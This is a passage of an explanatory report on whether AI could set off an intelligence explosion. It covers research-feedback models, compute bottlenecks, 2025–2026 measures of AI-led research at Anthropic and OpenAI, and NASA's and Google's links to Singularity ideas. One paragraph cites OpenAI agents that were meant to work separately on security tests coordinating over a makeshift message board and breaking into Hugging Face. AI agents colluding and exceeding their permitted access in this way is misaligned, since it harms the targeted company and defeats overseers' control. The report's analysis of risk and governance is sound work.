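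They also give other reasons to doubt the estimates. The 90% ranges for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies wholly above 1. Research effort and compute grew together in the past, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from larger machines. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, helps a lot in large training runs but little in small ones. Correcting for this would lower the estimates. The estimates could also be too low, because most ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and because a few brilliant artificial researchers might achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not.

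Chan and colleagues conclude only that an explosion is consistent with the evidence, but they think the stakes justify preparing for one. They fear that progress would outpace society's defences, since AI could speed up the design of a vaccine more easily than its manufacture and delivery. People might also lose control of systems they no longer build themselves. They cite an early example in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A company or government with a small lead might also widen it until no rival or court could check its power.

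Their first priority for policymakers is to find out what is happening inside AI companies, through standard reports on how much research AI systems do and how fast they improve, and perhaps through auditors who work on the premises. The second is for governments to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, including safety conditions for further development, options to pause particular work in data centres, and methods of verifying international agreements. GovAI's summary under the same title, dated 28 September 2026, mentions a "speed limit" on the growth of capabilities. The third priority is to prepare for the effects with emergency plans, better defences against misuse, and legal limits on how governments use AI. The authors recognise that a government could misuse controls to slow every company except a favourite.

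### Chips for experiments

Artificial researchers would need chips to test their ideas. This is the most serious objection to a software explosion, though Chan and colleagues call the evidence on it mixed. A larger workforce gets more out of the same chips if good judgement can replace some experiments, but the new researchers would mostly be waiting for chips if every promising idea needs a large test.

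Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which companies raise compute per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu worked out what an explosion requires when the number of chips is fixed.

| σ | Effect of more researchers on the same chips | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | They can replace compute | r above 1 |
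| Exactly 1 | They always help, but less than in proportion | r above 3, if compute is two thirds of the research input |
| Below 1 | They help up to a limit | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu point out that the last condition is hard to believe, because it would allow an explosion with a constant number of human researchers.

Ho and Whitfill consider the middle row a reasonable baseline, and all their estimates fall below the threshold on it. If compute is two thirds of the input, doubling the number of researchers raises research output by only 26%, so g falls from 2 to 1.26. Even with r at 1.9, the most favourable of the three central estimates, each doubling needs 1.44 times as much research as the last, so q is 1.44/1.26, or 1.14, and progress slows down.

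Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies shifted their budgets towards it, as companies do when chips can replace staff. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the latest models. Those models grew so quickly that such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if more researchers couldn't replace them. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce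 no extra progress.

The data can't show which version is right. They cover 27 company-years, and the figures for research compute all derive from one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year, which fixed the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, even though their second estimate is about that number. If raw compute were all that mattered, accounting for the size of the latest models should not have changed σ, but it changed σ completely. This is weak statistical evidence for a bottleneck and against the favourable result.

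The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what works in large models. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but they also make the largest models more capable for the same compute, so a test at the frontier still uses as many chips as before. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports research suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that matter most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. However, developers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size were good enough, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. But this would be a one-time gain, and it would sustain an explosion only if AI researchers kept finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests.

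A bottleneck need not prevent a large burst of progress. Suppose labour L and compute K have equal weight in the usual formula for research output:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is −0.2 (a σ of 0.83) and compute and labour have equal weights, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, so F can't exceed 32 times K. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure, about 30, as the largest speed-up from unlimited AI labour. If compute's weight is two thirds instead, the limit falls below 8. With equal weights and ρ at −1, it is only 2. Davidson quotes researchers at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, who knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

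If the limit were 30, a doubling that now takes 4.5 months would at first take less than five days. With r at 1.9, each doubling would take 44% longer than the last, but the first nine would still take only about nine months in total and would make software 500 times as efficient. The tenth would take four months, only slightly less than a doubling takes today. With r at 1.2, there would be six doublings in six months before the pace fell back to about today's. The loop would lose speed in both cases, but only after a change that most people would notice and that would meet the definition used by Chan and colleagues. A limit of 2 would not allow such a change.

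### Human tasks, data and training runs

Full automation of research may also arrive slowly or never. The human part of the work would then limit the pace, as factory work limits progress in chips. If people still do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast. An acceleration can therefore continue only while the human share keeps shrinking.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of better AI technology. One lets the same compute do more of the work that AI systems can already do, and the other reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If each doubling of the technology halves the human share, the limit on research speed doubles too. If each doubling reduces the share by only 7%, the limit barely rises, however many artificial researchers a company can run. The model leaves out shortages of compute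 for experiments and training, so it covers only one way the loop could stall.

Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which rapid automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they concede that nobody has data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

Data could run short as well. According to one projection, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Developers have partly escaped this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from those that pass a test. This method suits AI research fairly well, because a system can make a change and measure the result. It suits biology less, because getting a result may take months and cost a lot. A software explosion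 might therefore produce systems that are far better at AI research than at most other things.

Training time is harder to overcome, because a leading model can take three months or more to train. A minimum time for each round prevents the growth curve from becoming vertical, just as slow factory work does. Developers can respond by improving one model many times after its main training, and by using efficiency gains to shorten the training. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to halve training time can't also use that gain to train a more capable model.

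*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that growth would plausibly speed up while rounds of improvement got shorter, continue as a much steeper exponential once they could get no shorter, and then level off. If the shortest round took a month and doubled efficiency, software would still improve about 4,000-fold a year.

### Measuring the loop directly

Since r describes a world in which AI systems do all the research, it is a poor guide to the years before that. Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that also applies while people do part of the work. With each effect expressed as the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause, AI progress accelerates by itself if

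(effect of better algorithms on finding more) + (effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities × effect of capabilities on finding more) > 1

In most industries the first term alone is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The second term represents the feedback loop. When AI systems do all the work and their number grows in proportion to efficiency, the condition reduces to r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain itself only if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI tools help them imply a gain of about 9% since coding agents came into use. That would not yet be enough, though Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the feedback loop is getting stronger. Engineers can misjudge how much a tool helps them, so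 the true gap could easily be wider or narrower.

AI companies could supply much better numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI systems, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds to this list the time each round of training takes.

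The most informative measurement would be how much faster software improves when a company adds researchers but no chips. For an explosion to occur, doubling the artificial workforce on the same chips would have to raise research output by more than 44% if r is 1.9, or by more than 78% if r is 1.2. Ho and Whitfill propose varying compute instead, by randomly assigning researchers compute budgets of different sizes and comparing what they discover. They also want to test how often a method that works in a small training run works in a large one. Only a handful of companies could do this with the largest models.

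## What measurements of 2025 and 2026 show

No AI company appears to have run that experiment on its largest models. But since early 2025, companies have measured how much of their research AI systems do, and outside groups have measured how fast the systems improve. In an intelligence explosion, progress speeds up because AI systems do the research. Neither figure is enough to show that this has begun, though commentators often take either as a sign of it. A company can hand most of its programming to AI systems while its models improve at the old rate, if it lacks chips or good ideas rather than code. Models can also improve quickly just because companies spend more on them.

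*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes AI self-improvement with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number compares the strength of the feedback from AI systems to AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

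### How much of the work AI systems do

The figures below are self-reported by OpenAI and by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic's later R&D Automation Index, as described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
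| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day (2024 = 1) | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Agents' working time at OpenAI for each hour of human work | Under 1 hour, before June 2026 | 3.1 hours, mid-August 2026 |

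In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Articles later reported that this had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed it. The figure of over 80% in the first row counts only lines merged into the company's main codebase, and Anthropic explains that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. Amodei's forecast was months too early.

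Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the rise in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 research employees. Their median estimate was that they got about four times as much done with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

It could be much lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of the company's claims about research automation, warns that such surveys are hard to calibrate. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is a poor guide to their present value, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps.

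The R&D Automation Index is more relevant to the hypothesis because it covers research as well as programming. Anthropic built it from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, an AI system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, and over 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

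Anthropic notes that its own models did the rating. They may have rated consistently from month to month but been generous in choosing "leads" over "collaborates". Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

The 26% figure, even if accurate, doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI eliminated 26% of research hours and nothing else changed, research would be 35% faster. But the index doesn't measure hours, and AI systems also save time on work they don't lead.

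On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 hours in the table measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers it could do without.

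OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had many more chips. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

### Research that nobody can score automatically

AI systems do best when a program can check the result. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

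Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

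Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks without a score. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tables of data stop resembling the data a model learned from. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 got the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and further credit for experiments. The two groups of researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

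The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their initial ideas resembled the human authors' own. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer available to them never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, yet they kept adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

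In a rerun of one question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in most of the same ways, although it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. Twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a weak acceptance or better. Nearly all of those who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may do better.

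Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much this failure matters. Anthropic argues that flashes of insight are rare in AI research, that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If Anthropic is right, agents could speed up AI development considerably without being able to write a good conference paper, but people would still have to choose which experiments to run.

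There is some evidence that models are improving at those choices too. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly. When the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

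### How fast the systems improve

METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system can complete, usually with a 50% success rate. According to Anthropic's summary of METR's results, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in earlier years.

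That is very fast, but an intelligence explosion needs doubling times that keep shrinking, and the three Claude figures do not show this. The rise from four minutes to ninety took 4.5 doublings, or one every 2.7 months, while the rise from ninety minutes to twelve hours took only three, or one every four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lowers the middle figure to sixty minutes, which makes the pace nearly equal in the two years, at 3.1 and 3.3 months per doubling. Three models are too few to settle whether doubling times are shrinking, but a modest revision to one figure was enough to remove an apparent slowdown.

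In the same release, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, before a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR then ran short of hard tasks. It estimated that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, and it regards longer measurements as unreliable with its present tasks. Anthropic says the share of its research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. The best-known curve therefore became hard to read in the months when an effect on the pace of AI progress should have begun to appear.

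Other tests have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models reach top scores within months on tests designed to stay difficult for years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on the ceiling of any single test. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's flagship model 167 points. The best score thirteen months earlier was GPT-5's 150, so the frontier rose at about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which is close enough to call the pace steady. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as the exponential of the index, so on their scale a constant number of points a year is exponential growth, with a generation ratio of 1.

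### Whether AI systems are causing the speed

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. New training methods, especially those for models that reason at length before answering, are a more likely cause than AI-led research, because AI systems did little of the research at that time. At the start of 2025, Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

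A later jump came at a more suggestive time, around the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, examines Anthropic's own estimates of its models' scores on the index. If the trend line bends at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The increase is either less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on where the bend is placed. The data are not enough to determine which placement is right, and both results depend heavily on one strong model.

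Later scores make a lasting change of that size unlikely. At 28.8 points a year, scores would have risen 24 points in the ten months after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, but the best score from any company rose only 17 points in the thirteen months to September 2026.

Anthropic has also looked for the effect directly. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, it reports no sustained twofold acceleration of progress that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic is judging its own work here, but it has published so much about AI speeding up its research that it would have little reason to hide a positive result. The finding doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration, such as 50%.

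Outsiders would struggle to detect even a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast efficiency improves across the whole process of building a model, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Efficiency doubles nearly twice as often at the higher rate, so the gap between the estimates is almost as large as the effect Anthropic was looking for. Rapid progress would also be unsurprising even if AI were not speeding up its own development, because the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading companies two- to threefold.

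Cunningham and colleagues judge the feedback "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. Each point on Epoch's index has recently made research about 9% more productive, and they put the threshold at 15%. To calculate that threshold, they assume that research effort and software efficiency have each been tripling every year, so r, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, is about 1. They also estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5% on their exponential scale. The loop therefore sustains itself if each 1% gain in capability raises research effort by at least 1/6.5 of 1%, or about 0.15%, which they translate into 15% per point on the index.

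Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which they consider very likely too high. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is 9% per point. Research productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the whole period to meet the threshold.

An average can hide a recent change, though. If productivity had doubled over the first eleven points and again over the last five, the average would still be 9%, but the latest gain would be 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite one sign that the effect is growing, which is OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That growth shows that OpenAI values the agents, but it doesn't measure how much they discover. It also means that research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, in which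 case r is lower and the threshold is higher.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But OpenAI reports that agents' success rates on the tasks its researchers gave them generally rose between January and July. Both can be true if the systems are getting better at the jobs people choose to delegate but not at research problems in general. OpenAI's figures rely on an AI classifier to judge success and exclude cases where the outcome was uncertain.

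Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). AI companies differ from other software developers, but Anthropic has met a similar obstacle, because human review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code.

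Progress could also come in a short burst that might look like the start of an intelligence explosion while it lasted. Suppose a training run uses half its computing power on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. If AI makes the first process 52 times as fast, the whole run becomes only 1.96 times as fast, and speeding up that process further can never make the run more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI systems will help with some parts of model training much more than with others.

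AI research could still speed up substantially before AI systems fully automate it, a possibility that METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking. The absence of work at AL5 is therefore only weak evidence that the feedback loop in AI research is harmless.

### Signs in the wider economy

If runaway AI progress changes human affairs as the Singularity hypothesis predicts, the effects should eventually appear in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus worked out which signs to look for. In the production-driven version of his model, growth can explode only if computers and software readily replace other inputs (an elasticity of substitution above 1). Productivity growth should then keep rising, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income,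 and information technology should make up a growing share of capital.

Nordhaus tested for these and similar signs, mainly in American data, and concluded that the Singularity was not near. Productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had risen, but so slowly that the economy would take roughly a century to reach explosive growth if past trends continued.

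His data end before the release of ChatGPT, so they don't measure the effects of current AI systems. A newer survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, had similar results. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

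Economic tests such as Nordhaus's would also detect an explosion late, because they would register little until the gains spread through the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate soon. Progress could then speed up in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers quickly, while most industries still waited for data, experiments and customers.

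## What NASA and Google did between 1993 and 2012

People have long cited NASA and Google as proof that serious institutions accepted the Singularity hypothesis. They are usually thinking of the 1993 symposium where Vinge presented his paper, the launch of a school called Singularity University in 2009, and Google's hiring of Kurzweil in 2012.

An institution commits itself to very little by hosting a speaker or renting out a room. If it gives money, it presumably thinks the project is useful, though perhaps not for the founders' main reason. If it employs someone, it wants that person's work. It endorses the hypothesis only if it states, in its own name, that the hypothesis is true or likely. Press reports often did not distinguish between these acts.

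### A symposium for speculative ideas

Vinge gave his talk on 30 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, on the first day of a two-day symposium called VISION-21. Its sponsors were the Ohio Aerospace Institute and NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland, which worked mainly on engines and power systems. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), list 75 attendees, about half of them NASA staff.

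The organisers were volunteer scientists and engineers at Lewis who wanted NASA engineers to have somewhere to discuss ideas that were too immature for normal funding. One of them, Marc Millis, admitted that no breakthrough had come of it yet. In his opening essay, he explained that every technology follows an S-curve, and that an organisation skilled in one technology tends to keep refining it when it should be looking for the next. Kurzweil later based his case for acceleration on the same S-curve.

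At the group's smaller meetings inside Lewis, audience members filled in a worksheet, listing what was good and interesting about an idea before what was wrong with it. This was meant to restrain the engineers' habit of doubting first. The group chose ideas for being speculative and postponed judging them, so its invitation to Vinge is poor evidence that it thought he was right.

The organisers looked for main speakers who had contributed to two fields, and Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, qualified. The other main speakers were the roboticist Hans Moravec, the virtual-reality pioneer Myron Krueger and NASA's Carol Stoker, who studied how people on Earth might explore Mars through remote-controlled robots. Attendees contributed posters on simulating rocket engines, turning microwaves into electric power, and a "utility fog" of tiny robots that could link up to form any object. One man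 proposed an organisation to survey and eventually colonise the Milky Way.

NASA printed papers on all of these in the same volume. Publication there did not make an argument NASA policy or a NASA finding, and this applies to Vinge's paper as much as to work on colonising the galaxy. NASA's catalogue record for the volume, *Vision 21* (1993), files it under general astronautics and describes its subject as the technology that space exploration will need over the next thousand years. Vinge put a copyright notice in his own name on his copy of the paper, whereas work that NASA employees do as part of their jobs has no copyright in the United States. Publication gave his argument a permanent public record and a NASA report number, which made it easy to cite.

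The discussion notes show much interest but no agreement. In Vinge's own session, participants talked mostly about sculptors who design with computers and about public access to the Internet. In Moravec's session, participants questioned his assumption that intelligent machines would compete to survive. Some suggested that a society of such machines might become bureaucratic, or lose interest in the outside world once the machines could give themselves pleasure at will.

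Geoffrey Landis, the symposium's technical chairman and an employee of a NASA contractor, moderated the closing panel. He asked why programs that learn from the real world should become smarter than people, not just faster. Moravec answered that more speed and memory would let them solve bigger problems, which he considered the same as being smarter. Landis objected that discovering relativity would have been just as impressive if it had taken Einstein fifty years. Stoker, the only NASA employee on the panel, asked the others whether they wanted to build machines that would put people out of business within fifty years. Krueger expected people to invent new tasks for themselves, and Moravec thought they might live much as hunter-gatherers had, but off robots instead of the land.

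### A school on NASA's land

The second episode began with Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Peter Diamandis, chairman of the X PRIZE Foundation, which offers prizes for technical feats, said the idea for a school came from it, according to Pae, in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*. The model was the International Space University, which Diamandis had helped to set up in 1987. On 20 September 2008 Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, hosted a founding conference for the school there. Kurzweil and Diamandis announced Singularity University on 3 February 2009 at the TED conference in California, with Kurzweil as its chancellor.

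The school was not an accredited university. It offered a nine-week summer course for graduate students and three-day and ten-day courses for executives. NASA's announcement (2009) listed ten fields of study, one of which combined artificial intelligence and robotics. The others were nanotechnology, forecasting, computer networks, biotechnology, medicine (including ways to enhance healthy people), energy and the environment, space science, law and ethics, and business.

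Digital Trends' *From Google and NASA, Singularity U* reported that students spent three weeks on all ten fields, three on one of them and three on a project, and that the fee was $25,000. The founders hoped for 120 students. Diamandis reported in HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009) that the first class had 40, from 13 countries, and that their project was to design something that could improve the lives of a billion people within ten years. With ten fields to cover, machine intelligence was a small part of the timetable, but Kurzweil's ideas were prominent. He attended the opening week, when the students also watched *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about him.

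NASA announced that the school would occupy part of its research park at Ames under an "Enhanced Use Lease Agreement". Such leases let NASA rent out underused property and spend the income on maintaining its sites. Google had agreed the year before to rent land in the same park, and nobody took that to mean NASA was endorsing Google's products. NASA's announcement did not include the rent, so it is unclear whether the school paid less than the market rate.

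The announcement also called Worden "one of Singularity University's founders" and quoted him as saying he was proud to help launch the programme. NASA later added a note beneath the original text to clear up confusion about NASA staff as "Founders". According to the note, Worden had hosted the conference, and he and other Ames staff had advised the founders on NASA's behalf. Beyond that, no NASA employee helped run the school, and no Ames employee had a personal or financial interest in it. Staff could lecture or enrol there, as they could at other educational institutions.

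The mistaken description may have come from the school's publicity. SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009) reproduces the school's press release, which also lists Worden as a founder. NASA's release has the same quotation from Worden and nearly the same list of fields, and it gives the school's press agent as a contact.

NASA still did more than a landlord usually does, by hosting its tenant's founding conference and advising the founders. Worden also stayed enthusiastic. At the opening ceremony that summer, Diamandis recalled, he told the students "Welcome to Starfleet". But the clarification dealt only with people's roles and financial interests, not with whether Kurzweil's forecasts were right.

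### What Google paid for

Google was the school's first "corporate founder". Chris DiBona, who managed its open-source programmes, explained the company's support in the launch release by saying that the school would "fill a critical need" by focusing on exponentially growing technologies and their power to address the world's great problems. Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's inventors and then a Google vice president, praised the plan to build a network of future leaders and lectured to the first class.

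DiBona was speaking for Google, so his statement comes closest to an endorsement. He endorsed the modest core of Kurzweil's case, that some technologies improve exponentially and that people should prepare for the consequences. A person can believe that without expecting machines to surpass people or human affairs to change beyond recognition. Neither DiBona nor Cerf mentioned superhuman intelligence.

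Google gave Singularity University $250,000, according to *NASA Ames helps Singularity University get off the ground*, which also names three individual donors who gave at least $100,000 each. Digital Trends reported that Google gave $1 million. The lower figure is more likely, because the article that gives it also cites a Google spokesman and because IEEE Spectrum's *California Dreamin* gives $250,000 as the minimum for a corporate founder. That amount would have paid for ten students at the advertised fee. Google then held about $16 billion in cash and short-term investments, so even $1 million would have been a trivial amount to risk on an interesting experiment.

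The ties between Google's leaders and the school went beyond the gift. Co-founder Larry Page backed the school personally and later spoke there. The Center for Public Integrity reports that he and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, both associated themselves with it. Page's beliefs could matter a great deal at a company he helped to control, but his interest in the school doesn't show which of Kurzweil's claims he accepted.

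### "Growing mainstream acceptance"

On the day of the launch, Gelles (2009) reported in the *Financial Times* that Google and NASA were backing a school that would prepare scientists for an era of machines smarter than people. He wrote that their support showed "the growing mainstream acceptance of Mr Kurzweil's views", including the view that AI would surpass humans before the middle of the century.

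Gelles's article appeared about half a day before NASA published anything. Keith Cowing, who runs the independent website NASA Watch, complained in *Singularity University* (Cowing, 2009) that he had searched NASA's sites at six that morning, Eastern time, and found nothing about the school, although newspapers in several languages were already reporting NASA's support. He came across the agency's release just after one in the afternoon. Gelles quoted Kurzweil and Diamandis, who had good reason to emphasize their famous partners. Even some Singularitarians learned of the school from his article. On SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had founded, Riikonen (2009), in *Google, NASA and Kurzweil to found "Singularity University"*, copied the text and asked whether anyone knew more.

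Later details support only part of what Gelles wrote. The lease shows that Ames considered the school an acceptable tenant. Much of the curriculum would be useful even to someone who thought Kurzweil's dates absurd, since students can use biotechnology to reduce hunger whether or not machines ever become more intelligent than people. NASA then issued a clarification that removed the best evidence for Gelles's reading, the claim that the director of a NASA centre had founded the school.

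Gelles was right in a weaker sense. By 2009 NASA and Google were willing to be publicly associated with the word "Singularity", and Kurzweil had become respectable enough to do business with. But IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, called the school "Kurzweil's Klown Kollege" and suggested that Google was risking its reputation. Gelles himself sounded less impressed eleven weeks after the launch. In *A crash course in emerging technologies*, Gelles (2009) described visiting a "spare one-room office" on NASA's campus and called the school "pseudo-academic".

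The magazine piece *The School of Future Knocks* called Google and NASA's support for Singularity University Kurzweil's "latest vindication". Some accounts overstated NASA's role. TechRadar's headline, *Nasa and Google fund futurology school*, presented NASA as a donor when it was the school's landlord, and IEEE Spectrum likewise wrote that both were "bankrolling" the school. In October 2013, Wikipedia's *Singularity University* still listed NASA among the school's "corporate founding partners and sponsors". Slashdot's *NASA and Google To Back New "Singularity University"* had correctly reported on launch day that NASA was providing space and Google money. Time later described the school as "hosted by NASA", with Google as a founding sponsor.

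### Google hires Kurzweil

In December 2012 Kurzweil joined Google as one of its many directors of engineering, to work on machine learning and language processing. Kurzweil said Page recruited him personally. His team later worked on Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers to messages.

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, welcomed Kurzweil by praising his work on character and speech recognition, his reading machine for blind people, and his ambitious long-term thinking. He did not mention the Singularity. Norvig had co-written the textbook passage about S-curves, so he could evidently want Kurzweil as a colleague without sharing his forecast.

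Google had ordinary reasons to hire Kurzweil, who had spent decades teaching computers to read print and recognise speech. Employing him was still a larger commitment than the 2009 gift, because it gave him a salary, a team and access to the company's data and computers. The hire suggests that Page thought Kurzweil's ideas about language and the brain might lead to useful products. A company can think that and still regard 2045 as a wild guess, or have no view on it.

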